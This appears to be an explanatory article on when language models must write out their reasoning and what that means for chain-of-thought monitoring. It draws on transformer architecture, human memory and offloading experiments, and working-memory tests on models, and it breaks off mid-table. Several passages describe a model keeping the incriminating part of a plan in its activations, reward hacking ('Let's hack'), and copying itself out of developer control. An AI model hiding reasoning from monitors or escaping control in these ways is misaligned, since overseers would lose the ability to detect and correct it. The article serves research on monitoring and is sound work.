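# When a task forces a language model to write out its reasoning, and what that means for monitoring

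## What visible reasoning is and why a hard task might require it

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes for itself before it answers. Researchers found in the early 2020s that models solve more problems when a prompt asks them to think out loud, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write such text at length before they answer a question or take an action. The text is mostly ordinary language, so others can read it, and the reader is usually another AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them.

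How useful such a monitor is depends on whether the model could have done the same reasoning without writing it out. If it could, a bad plan may never appear in the text being monitored. Some tasks seem to require the model to write out its reasoning because of how the network runs.

### One forward pass

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, using the previous layer's output, and then a second block transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's numbers into a score for every possible next token, and the system picks one. One run through all the layers is called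 a forward pass, and it produces one token. That token then becomes part of the input for the next pass.

A language model's computation can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Information can move up its own column, or attention can carry it to a later column one row up, but it can't move down. If layer 30 of a 40-layer model computes a useful fact at the tenth token, layer 31 can use that fact at the tenth token or any later one. Layer 5 can't use it at any token unless the model writes the fact down, which returns it to the bottom row with all 40 layers ahead of it.

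A longer input does not change this. It adds columns, not rows: as He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, put it, more input makes the computation wider, and only a token fed back in makes it deeper. A model that writes a thousand tokens has put its information through a thousand passes in a row. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe the same limit as a contrast between parallel and serial work. A serial step is one that cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. Within a pass the transformer does a vast amount side by side and only a little in sequence. (The "opaque serial depth" of their title is the longest run of serial steps between points that people can read. In a standard transformer it is proportional to the number of layers, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026),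 in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note.)

The route back to the bottom of the stack also carries little information. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls it an information bottleneck, because the network has to reduce its activations, the numbers inside it, to a choice of one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about seventeen bits. This helps a monitor, because everything that returns to the bottom of the stack appears in the written text.

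This describes the ordinary transformer. Some newer designs run the same layers several times for each token. The forum post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that in some of these designs, an early run can read what a late run stored at a previous token, so information can return from late runs to early ones without going through the text.

### The safety argument and its stated limits

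*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and elsewhere, bases a safety argument on the transformer architecture. It argues that the worst things an AI system might do, such as carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack or copying itself out of its developer's control undetected, require planning. Planning requires a place to store intermediate results so that later reasoning can build on them, and in a transformer a long enough sequence of such results must pass through the chain of thought. A model that plans something hard therefore has to write some of the plan where a monitor can read it.

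Korbak and colleagues call this the "externalized reasoning property". Its first part is that the model must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, and its second is that people can by default understand that chain of thought. The architecture supports only the first part, because it doesn't stop a model from using words in a private sense. Support for the second part comes from training. Models first learn by predicting human text, and using words as people do helps with that. Later training rewards right answers whether or not the reasoning is legible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this later training has so far shaped the text less than the first stage did, but warn that much more of it could change that.

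The position paper acknowledges that the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so a chain could contain the harmless-looking part of a plan while the incriminating part stays in the activations. The paper also leaves open whether serious harm requires hard reasoning. As people give AI systems more high-stakes work, some damaging acts will take very little thought. For example, a system authorized to pay invoices could pay the wrong one without an elaborate plan. The property also covers fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning inside their activations.

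The architecture ensures that a long enough sequence of steps won't fit in a single pass, but we can't tell from the architecture which tasks need a sequence that long. It is easy to guess wrong, as a familiar sum shows.

### Multiplying with and without paper

Multiplying 1,234 by 5,678 digit by digit involves sixteen small products, such as 4 × 8. None of them depends on another, so a network can compute them all at once. But the final value of each column depends on the carry from the column to its right. The units column gives 32, which leaves a 2 and carries a 3. The tens column gives 52, which the carry raises to 55, leaving a 5 and carrying a 5. The hundreds column gives 61, which becomes 66, and the remaining columns follow in the same way.

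A two-layer transformer can learn to do four-digit multiplication without writing out its steps, even though the task appears to call for them. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on questions and answers alone. These models got under 1% of problems right, whether they had two layers or twelve. The team trained another two-layer model on examples with the working written out, then removed the working in stages until none remained. That model scored 100% without writing any working. The models that failed therefore had enough layers but never learned to use them for this task.

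The answer in this experiment ran from the units digit upward, so each finished digit went back in as input and may have made the next carry easier. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026), the answer starts from the highest digit, which already depends on the carries below it. Their six-layer model got 1% right when the digits stood next to each other, 89% when a space separated them, and 100% with written working. They also found the carry inside the network. In up to 84% of cases, replacing the internal state at a single space with the state from a different problem changed the next digit to what that problem's carry would have given.

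Written steps help a great deal with multiplication, but the task doesn't require them. Multiplication is less serial than the schoolbook method makes it look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite known circuits for it whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025), updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right, up to nine digits by nine. The score counts right answers regardless of how the model reached them.

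### Short of room or short of steps

Paper helps a person with this calculation for a different reason. A person can take as many steps as they have patience for, but human working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information during a task, runs out of room. By the time they have worked out 6,170,000, they have forgotten 9,872.

A transformer has no such shortage because its attention reaches every token of its input, though it can run out of layers. In the successful model that Bai and colleagues analyzed, the first layer stored the digit products at earlier tokens, and the second layer retrieved them when needed.

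People and transformers can need to write things down for different reasons. Most people asked to repeat twenty random digits read aloud to them will want a pencil, while a model with the digits in its input only has to copy them. Another task gives a starting digit and a printed list of forty instructions, such as "add 3", "double it" and "keep the last digit". A person can do this without paper because they only have to remember one digit at a time. A transformer that must answer at once has to fit forty updates, each dependent on the one before, into a fixed number of layers, unless it finds a shortcut.

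"Working memory" is a fair description of what the written text does, but it is a poor guide to when a model needs it. Research on human note-taking suggests that the need depends on how much a task requires someone to hold in mind. The model's architecture suggests that it depends on the longest sequence of steps that each rely on the one before, which complexity theory can determine for some tasks. Many hard tasks demand a lot by both measures, so correctly predicting that a model will need to write out its reasoning on them is weak evidence for either view.

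### Need and habit

A long chain of thought does not show that the task required one. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it. According to Hagendorff (2025), reinforcement learning, or training by reward, teaches reasoning models to avoid large internal leaps and spread their inferences over many tokens. A model trained this way may well write out 12 × 12 in steps even when it doesn't need to. This propensity is useful to a monitor while it lasts, but it could weaken if the model is penalized for length or becomes aware that something is reading its text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on necessity and how much on propensity.

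An experiment by He and colleagues tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by erasing it before they answered. Open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters first finished reasoning through problems from two sets of competition mathematics, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did no harm, but shuffling the individual tokens did as much damage as erasing everything. The answers plainly came from the content of the text.

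That still doesn't show that a written chain is necessary, because these models had learned to reason in writing and were prevented from doing so only when tested. A model trained differently might have solved more without a chain, as the two-layer multiplier did, and nobody knows the best possible score on those two sets without one. It would help to know a given model's no-CoT capability, meaning what it can solve when it must answer immediately. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) track this along with CoT controllability, which is how well a model can obey instructions about what its chain may contain. They call both measures imperfect proxies, and conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they scale.

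### Faithful text and useful text

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the true causes of the model's answer. Monitorability, by contrast, is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour from what it can observe. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lets the monitor use actions, outputs and any other available evidence as well as the chain of thought.

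A chain of thought can be faithful without being useful to a monitor, or the reverse. An unfaithful chain might omit half of what influenced the model, yet a monitor would still catch the model if the chain contained the words "Let's hack", a phrase that Korbak and colleagues quote from real reasoning traces. Another chain might truthfully report every step of a calculation but give no hint of what the result is for. A chain can also be necessary for a task without having either property, since the proofs in He and colleagues also hold for text that no person could read.

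This affects how to interpret the many findings of unfaithful reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argued that researchers have relied too much on tasks where the model does not need its chain of thought and the text can be a mere performance. The point is fair, but applying it requires knowing which tasks do need one. *Monitoring Monitorability* addressed the question more directly and found that monitors with access to the model's chain of thought outperformed monitors given only its actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. It concluded that leading models were generally monitorable, with exceptions. More recently, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening,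 some faster than the institute had expected.

### What to ask of a case

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) includes an example in which a very small model had to multiply 983 by 43. It wrote out six partial products, from 36,000 down to 9, all of them correct, and then gave the answer as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format had a line for each product but none for a running total, so the model had to add all six numbers in a single step. An account based on serial steps would predict an error there. A monitor could have caught the mistake by adding the six numbers itself, but it could not have learned how the model got 43,992, because the model never wrote out the addition.

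## When people write things down: experiments on memory load and offloading

Psychologists have been measuring how much people can hold in mind since the 1880s. Much more recently, some of them began letting people use pencil and paper during a memory test and recording who did. The results matter here because anyone who expects a language model to need its chain of thought on "hard" tasks is drawing on an analogy with the people in these experiments.

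### How much people can hold at once

The modern account of working memory dates from 1974, when the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked people to keep a string of digits in mind while solving short reasoning problems. A long string slowed the reasoning but didn't stop it. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that people have more than a single short-term store. They proposed a loop that retains words through silent repetition, a scratchpad for images, and a central executive that directs attention. Psychologists still distinguish tests of short-term memory, in which people only hold information in mind, from tests of working memory, in which they do something else at the same time.

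George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven "chunks" in short-term memory. A chunk is any familiar pattern that a person treats as one unit, so the letters F, B and I are three chunks for a small child and one for most American adults. Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) points out that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and partly as a rhetorical device, and draws on many kinds of data to argue that the real limit is three to five. Cowan suggests that this limit applies to the focus of attention. Other stores can hold items briefly without attention, and they are limited by how long items last rather than by how many fit. A person who repeats seven digits under their breath may therefore have far fewer than seven in focus.

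People can also fail at a task that doesn't require them to remember anything. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, measure a task's complexity by the number of variables a person has to relate in a single step. If a fertilizer helps crops more in wet soil than in dry, two variables interact, the fertilizer and the soil's moisture. If the difference between wet and dry soil is larger for wheat than for barley, there are three variables, and if it is larger for wheat only in warm years, there are four. To understand the last case, a person has to consider all four together.

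Halford and other colleagues gave thirty academics bar graphs of interactions like these, with incomplete descriptions to fill in. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports that accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and that people did no better than chance on five-way interactions. A news release from the University of Queensland (2005) quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The participants had the graphs and descriptions in front of them, so a better memory for facts would not have helped.

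Halford and colleagues describe two ways around this limit. People can combine several variables into one, but then they can't see how the combined variables relate to each other. Or they can split the task into a longer series of steps that each involve fewer variables. This is why people doing schoolbook multiplication work out the digit products one at a time, although a network can compute them in parallel. The same limit is the reason for much of what people write down.

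### Letters, paper and a choice

In 2015 the psychologists Risko and Dunn tested when people write things down. Participants saw on a screen how long the next list would be, then heard two, four, six, eight or ten letters, at about one a second, and had to recall them in order. In half of the experiment they could choose to use a pencil and paper, and in the other half they had to rely on memory.

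Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, ran this test with 158 students, who wrote down more of the lists as the lists grew:

| Letters in the list | Lists written down | Accuracy with paper allowed | Accuracy without paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 37% | 91% | 92% |
| 6 | 78% | 85% | 35% |
| 8 | 94% | 80% | 7% |
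| 10 | 97% | 68% | 1% |

Without paper, accuracy fell sharply between four and six letters, near Cowan's limit, and writing became much more common at the same point. The students always did the trials with paper first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 73 percentage points at eight letters. In *Offloading items from memory*, Morrison and Richmond (2020) fixed their methods in advance, tested 114 students and varied the order of the trials with and without paper. They too found that writing became more common as lists got longer, and that it raised accuracy at six letters and above.

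Much of the writing did not improve accuracy on lists shorter than six letters. The students in the 2025 experiment wrote down more than a third of the four-letter lists, yet they were no more accurate with paper than without it. In Morrison and Richmond's experiment, the 39 people who ever wrote down a two-letter list scored slightly worse on those lists than they did from memory. The researchers suspect that writing takes a little attention away from listening. Students wrote down nearly every ten-letter list and still got about a third wrong, probably because it is easy to mishear a letter or fall behind at one letter a second.

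The length of a list is a much better guide to whether someone will write it down than the quality of that person's memory. Risko and Dunn found that people with poorer memories wrote more, but their sample was small. Morrison and Richmond found a correlation of only −0.01 between how well people did without paper and how often they wrote when they had it. Chiappe and colleagues found a weak overall correlation of −0.15, which was not statistically significant. When they analyzed each list length separately, the relation was reliable only at six letters, where some people can manage without paper and others can't.

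### Effort, confidence and habit

People can also look again instead of remembering. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) had people copy a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen, picking up each block with a mouse. Most people could memorize two or three blocks at a glance, but they often looked at the same block in the pattern twice, once before picking up a matching block and again before putting it down, as if they collected its colour first and its position only when they needed it. In *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz concludes that remembering takes more effort than moving the eyes, and that people balance the two according to the effort each requires.

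If that is right, making it harder to look should make people remember more. Chiappe and colleagues describe a later version of the task in which people had to open a window to see the pattern. When the experimenters added a delay to each opening, people opened the window less often, relied more on memory and made worse copies.

Sam Gilbert has studied the same trade-off with reminders. In the basic experiment, people drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but have to remember an exception, such as moving number 3 to the top. They can keep the exception in mind, or drag the 3 close to the top edge at the start as a reminder, much as someone leaves a parcel by the front door. Morrison and Richmond report that people set more reminders when they had three exceptions to remember instead of one, and when a second task interrupted them.

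Gilbert and colleagues later gave people ten points for each correct circle if they relied on memory, and fewer if they used reminders. Someone who remembers 55% of the exceptions unaided, and all of them with reminders, can expect 5.5 points per circle from memory. That person should use reminders if a correct circle then earns six points, but not if it earns five. People used reminders more often than would have maximized their expected score.

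Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) reviews such findings and explains them through metacognition, people's judgments about their own thinking. Cognitive offloading means using physical action to reduce the mental work of a task. In their account, people offload when they judge that their memory will fail or take too much effort to use. These judgments can be wrong in either direction, so people can write down more or less than they need to.

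In the four experiments of *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, people learned pairs of words and could save some of them on a computer. They saved the hardest pairs, and their confidence in their memory predicted when they would use the saved pairs. In one of Gilbert's experiments, confidence predicted who set reminders even though it was unrelated to how well people remembered. Paying people for correct answers reduced the number of excess reminders they set, which suggests that some of the excess came from a dislike of mental effort, but it did not eliminate the excess. Other people set too few reminders. Scarampi and Gilbert found that adults aged 65 to 84 overestimated their memory in the circle task, and that they still did worse than younger adults when both groups were free to set reminders.

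But confidence matters less in some tasks than in others. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* cites a pattern-copying experiment in which researchers lowered people's confidence with false feedback. Those people thought they had relied more on looking at the pattern, but they had not. In the letter test, Chiappe and colleagues found that neither confidence nor the effort of writing predicted how often people wrote. Their motivation to get the letters right did, though all three measures together explained only 6% of the variation.

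Habit also had an effect. Before the letter test, some students practised on lists of two to six letters and others on lists of six to ten. In the test, those who had practised on the long lists wrote down 34% of the two-letter lists, compared with 13% for those who had practised on the short lists. About a quarter of the long-list group wrote down every list, though the group didn't think of writing as any easier than before. Chiappe and colleagues think these students had settled on a strategy and kept to it, which spares a person from deciding each time.

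### What people can say about their own thinking

The false feedback changed people's accounts of what they had done without changing what they did. Many psychologists distrusted such accounts altogether. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argued that researchers could use these accounts if they understood how people produce them. In their model, people can say aloud what they are attending to, which is whatever short-term memory holds at that moment, and can sometimes retrieve what they attended to a little earlier. They can't report anything that never passed through short-term memory.

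Ericsson and Simon give the example of multiplying 17 by 45 mentally. At various points, short-term memory might hold the 45, the 17, the 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765, and a person thinking aloud could mention any of these. But the person could not explain how they know that 3 and 4 make 7, because they retrieve that sum from long-term memory and only the result reaches short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon expect a spoken record to capture steps lasting as little as a second or two. Recognizing a familiar face takes a fraction of that time and leaves no intermediate steps to describe.

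Thinking aloud in this sense seems to change people's thinking very little. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, forty people who talked while solving problems about pairs of letters were as successful as twenty who worked in silence, though the talkers took about 50% longer. But asking people for reasons can affect how well they do. Gagné and Smith made some people give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those people found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. According to Ericsson and Simon, a demand for explanation can make people do extra reasoning, so it changes the process that the researcher hoped to observe.

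People asked afterwards may also be wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they had behaved as they did, and found them no better than outside observers at naming the influences. Ericsson and Simon argue that this happened because the questions were about things those people had never paid attention to, so they had to infer an answer instead of remembering one.

People can honestly report how they reached an answer and still omit something that led to it, even if they attended to it at the time. In a 1931 study by Maier, people received a hint while working on a puzzle. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, while those who described it as arriving all at once did not remember one. According to Ericsson and Simon, a thought that immediately triggers the next process may stay in short-term memory too briefly for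 anyone to report it.

People also tend to fall silent, or leave more out, when they are visibly struggling. With the letters, they did the reverse and wrote most on the hardest lists. The difference is probably that people can look back at notes, so writing them takes a burden off memory. Speech leaves nothing to look back at, and putting a thought into words can take attention away from the task. A chain of thought is closer to notes in this respect, since a model can use everything it has written so far.

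### What practice moves inside

Ericsson and Simon compare practice to compiling a computer program. A computer can translate and run a program one instruction at a time, or translate the whole program before running it. The second method, compiling, typically makes a program about ten times as fast, but the program is then harder to change and can be inspected at fewer points. Ericsson and Simon argue that, similarly, once a person has practised a mental routine enough, its intermediate results stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner doing the same task.

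Some of their evidence comes from people learning lists of word pairs. Dean and Martin first gave learners lists containing words that could link the two halves of a new pair, and most learners reported using at least one such link. Those who went through the new list ten more times after mastering it reported fewer links. In a study of mental multiplication, two of the faster participants began, with practice, to say only the problem and the intermediate results, and they complained that saying everything interfered with their thinking. A group of clinical psychologists took two or three times as long to make judgments when they had to explain them, and they seem to have weighed the evidence differently.

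A routine can also become automatic without the person noticing its pattern. Rees and Israel gave people a series of anagrams that all used the same rearrangement, with the fifth and fourth letters moved to the front. People solved them quickly but did not report the pattern. When an anagram had two answers, they picked the one that fitted the pattern. They did notice the pattern when the rearrangement was more complicated.

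Practice can sometimes replace writing things down. In the best-known case, reported in 1980, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon trained a student to repeat strings of digits. More than 230 hours of practice raised the student's limit from 7 digits to 79, a length almost anyone else would need to write down. The student, a keen runner, learned to turn groups of digits into running times and store them in long-term memory. With letters, the limit fell back to about six, so practice had improved the student's memory for digits without enlarging short-term memory.

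Practice has this effect only if people practise working in their heads. The students who practised on long lists of letters got used to writing things down and did so more afterwards, even when they didn't need to. Scarampi and Gilbert likewise found that people who had to use reminders in the first half of an experiment tended to keep using them in the second half, when they were optional.

### Four predictions

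These findings suggest four predictions about when a system will work internally and when it will write things down. The predictions rest on different mechanisms, which matters for a system that has plenty of storage but can take only a limited number of serial steps.

Writing should increase with load, which in people is mainly the amount they have to remember. A ten-letter list takes more memory than a two-letter list, but it doesn't require a longer chain of reasoning, because no letter depends on the one before it. None of these experiments lengthened the chain of dependent steps while keeping the amount to remember constant, and we can't infer what would happen in that case from the rising figures in the letter test. Halford's work connects load with serial steps only indirectly, since people who can't relate enough variables at once may have to work through them in sequence.

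Some writing will be optional, so the presence of notes is poor evidence that someone needed them. The absence of notes is also poor evidence that someone didn't need them, as the older adults who set too few reminders show. Taking the paper away is a better test. People wrote down 37% of the four-letter lists but did just as well without paper. With eight letters, their performance without paper fell almost to zero.

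Practice should reduce how much people write down. It can help with storage, as it did for the runner, who gained somewhere else to store the digits. In arithmetic, it can also remove serial steps, as when a child remembers the sum of 3 and 4 instead of counting up from 3. In both cases, the benefit should be greatest on material similar to what was practised, and there may be none if people practised by writing things down.

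One prediction is that automatic steps will never appear in a report. Of the four, it bears most directly on serial steps, because a practised routine may still go through several stages in order without leaving a trace of any of them. Even willing and honest people can't report stages that never reached their short-term memory, and if pressed for more detail, they will probably guess. This prediction also limits the one about load, because a person who has automated most of a long and demanding task may have very little to write down.

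## Memory tests given to language models

Many tests of working memory consist of letters, digits and short instructions, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. But a person sees or hears each letter once and then has to remember it, while a model can attend to every letter in its input. A model and a person may therefore get the same score for different reasons.

### The n-back task

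In the n-back task, people see letters one at a time and decide whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. Suppose n is two and the letters are K, T, K, R, R. The third letter matches because the letter two places earlier is also K. The fifth doesn't match, because the R before it is only one place earlier. Psychologists call this kind of near miss a lure. To avoid mistaking lures for matches, people have to keep the last few letters in order and update them at every step, and most do much worse once n reaches three.

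Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5. For each n from one to three, they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, each with eight matches. They measured sensitivity, which is how far apart the responses to matches and non-matches are, in units of their spread, with zero meaning chance. Sensitivity fell as n rose and reached about 1 at n = 3, which the team took to be the model's limit, much like a person's. They suggested the limit might come from the model's architecture. Asking the model to think step by step did not remove the limit, but the prompt told it to explain each answer after giving it, so the explanation could not help with that letter. GPT-4 did far better, but the team did not test it beyond n = 3 because of the cost.

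Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2024) reported in *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models* that larger models still had serious difficulty with n-back and that the effect of different prompts varied. Hu and Lewis (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that this version showed all the letters at once. It therefore made different demands from the usual task.

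Hu and Lewis also objected more broadly that a model with a low score may have misunderstood the task. They had models name the letter n places back before judging whether it matched the current one, which reveals the task a model is actually doing. On 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time, and its answers fitted 1-back throughout. Gemma 2 27B began correctly but had drifted into 1-back by about halfway through the sequence. It drifted further when the researchers planted 1-back answers in its history, so its own mistakes were probably misleading it. GPT-3.5 drifted in a similar way, so its limit of three was probably in large part a failure to keep to the task. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 57% on 10-back. Its 10-back score rose to 72% when it first saw worked examples of the easier versions.

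In another version, Hu and Lewis had the models write out the last few letters at every step, and accuracy also rose significantly, even for the weakest models. This probably made the right letter easier to find, because a model can produce each new list by copying the previous one and moving every letter down a place. It did not restore anything the model had lost, since the letters were already in the input.

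### Finding an item and using it

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, ran the task again on 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models judged each letter immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Their median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.52 at n = 6. At n = 2, they typically accepted as matches 79% of the lures next to the right position, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

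The models kept track of the letters but made little use of that information in their answers. When they missed a true match at n = 2, the parts of the attention mechanism that matter most for this task were focused on the wrong place only 16% of the time. Gong also trained a simple classifier to distinguish true matches from lures using the models' internal activations. At n = 2 the classifier was almost perfect, while the models' own answers were only slightly better than chance.

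To find out why, Gong partly erased the network's internal information about the identity of every letter except the right one. Sensitivity rose in 42 of 43 comparisons, and in the largest model it rose from 1.60 to 3.38 at n = 3. Sharpening the attention had almost no effect. Gong concludes that the other letters interfere with the decision, which is also how some psychologists explain the limits of human working memory. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) had already found signs of such interference.

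Gong then trained very small transformers on n-back alone. Those with two layers and a suitable way of marking position did about equally well at every n from one to six. One layer can copy the letter from n places back to the current position, and the next can compare the two letters. Raising n therefore increases the load without adding serial steps. The pretrained models all had at least six layers, and they still did worse as load increased. But since a two-layer network can learn the task without writing anything, load alone does not make writing necessary here.

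Digit tests show a similar gap between storing information and using it. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, asked six open models to repeat 50 digits, about seven times as many as most people can manage, and all six were almost perfect. Their accuracy at repeating 15 digits backwards ranged from 0% for Qwen2-7B to 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. People can typically reverse about five digits. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 leading models.

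*CogBattery* (2026), which compared 54 models with people, found the contrast even on short lists. Models scored 75% at repeating nine digits, compared with 33% for people, but only 61% at reversing three digits, compared with 96% for people. The paper warns that "these are not capacity estimates", because the models could still see the digits. Reversing a list also doesn't take a long chain of steps, since a model can copy each digit of the answer directly from its place in the list.

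De Langis and colleagues found that written reasoning did not reliably improve models' performance on memory tests. It helped some weaker models to reverse digits, but their scores were still well short of perfect. It gave no consistent benefit on a test that involved remembering words while judging sentences. The models often repeated nearly the same step until they ran out of tokens. These were small models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and their training had probably not prepared them for tasks like these.

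Other work suggests that the difficulty depends on how many similar items compete. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and found that they retrieved information less accurately with more overwritten values, regardless of the input's total length. When there is less competition, recent models may show no limit at all. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), nine models, including GPT-5.4, scored close to the maximum on human memory tasks. Imitating a person's limits required building a system that answered only from a separate store, modelled on the human limit of about four chunks.

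### Holding an unwritten number

In all these tests, the items stay in the model's input. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model can therefore look up the answer, whereas a person has to remember it. The paper instead proposes asking the test-taker to choose a number between one and ten, keep it hidden, and answer questions about it. A person who has chosen seven can say that the number is greater than five and is not four. A model can give the same replies without having chosen a number, because each reply is a plausible continuation of the conversation. The paper concludes that models fail to maintain such a hidden choice.

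The architecture allows a model to remember a choice it has not written down, because attention could carry the choice to higher layers at later tokens. But models learn mostly from text, and remembering an unwritten choice rarely helps predict ordinary text.

The result is mildly encouraging for monitoring, because a model that can't retain an unwritten choice would have to write down any plan it needs to follow for long. But asking a model to think of a number tests only whether it retains an unwritten choice on request. A model might learn to retain one if its training rewarded it for doing so.

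### Written reasoning and human response times

The closest comparison between people's thinking and models' written reasoning used reasoning problems rather than memory tests. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared the time people took over reasoning problems with the length of the chain of thought that a reasoning model wrote for the same problems. An early version covered four areas of reasoning, and the version in the journal PNAS covered seven tasks. Within a task, the problems that took people longer also led to longer chains. Chain length also predicted human times across tasks, and MIT News reports that the kinds of problem that required the most processing from the models were the ones that took people the most time.

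Part of such a match could come from reading time, because longer problems take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checked this with problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Problem length correlated with human response time (0.67), so the researchers removed its effect from both measures. The length of the chains from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, still had a highly significant relation to human response time.

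People and reasoning models evidently find many of the same problems hard. This does not show that the models needed to write out their reasoning, because the studies compare the models' written text with human response times, and people do that thinking mostly in their heads. If anything, the match raises the question of how much of the models' work could also have been done internally.

A correlation also doesn't measure the overall amount of text. If a model wrote three times as much as it needed on every problem, the correlation with human times would be the same. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two GPT-OSS models and found that changing their reasoning budget did not change how closely their token counts tracked human times. The paper also calls token count a coarse measure of computation, since the amount of computation per token can vary.

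Reasoning models write more than they need. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, often checks its work several times after reaching the right answer. According to the technology news site The Decoder, researchers at several US universities found that R1 writes about 300 more tokens when it squares a number than when it adds numbers and then squares the total, even though the second task has an extra step. R1 was also less accurate on the second task, so it may write too much on one problem and too little on another.

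*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment that made reasoning models skip their thinking and write a solution directly. On MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, several attempts without thinking solved 36% of the problems, compared with 35% for a single attempt with full thinking, and used about a quarter of the tokens in total. Because a program can check formal proofs, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Most of the thinking text was replaceable on these problems, but the experiment does not measure what a model can do without writing, because the proofs themselves contain written steps.

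The text can also track difficulty without describing the computation accurately. MIT's McGovern Institute, where the PNAS study originated, reports that the chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. The researchers infer that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* lists replies to several critics' published comments on the study, including the argument that chains need not be faithful to account for the effort of human thinking. That is a reasonable defence of a comparison of effort, but a monitor has to rely on the text's content as well as its length.

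### Which human predictions hold for models

The prediction about optional writing has the most support of the four from the human experiments. R1's repeated checking resembles the way some students wrote down two-letter lists they could easily have remembered.

People write more as they have more to remember, but this prediction needs modifying for language models, because a model that can repeat 50 digits has no shortage of storage. Models have trouble when many similar items compete at the moment of use. Reciting the letters in n-back reduced that trouble, so a model might benefit from writing more as the competition increases. None of these memory studies measured whether models choose to do so. The response-time studies found longer chains on harder problems, but problems can be hard because of load, serial steps or both.

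Training can remove a model's need to write out its reasoning, as practice sometimes can for people. The two-layer n-back models and the small transformer from Bai and colleagues, which learned multiplication without written working, are clear examples. Reasoning models may not write less even when they no longer need to, because their training has them write out their reasoning.

This work has not properly tested the remaining prediction, that automatic steps will not appear in a report. Gong's classifier detected information inside the models that their answers did not reflect, but the models barely used it, so it was not a hidden step towards their answers. A proper test requires a case where an unwritten step can be shown to have influenced the result.

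### Separating load from serial steps

A valid test would vary memory load while keeping the number of serial steps fixed, then vary the number of steps while keeping the load fixed. It would also compare answers given with and without written reasoning. For example, a test could give a model forty instructions that change the digits in several boxes. The model would then add up the boxes that count toward the answer and give the last digit of the total, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time in every version.

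| Version of the task | Digits to keep track of | Longest chain of updates |
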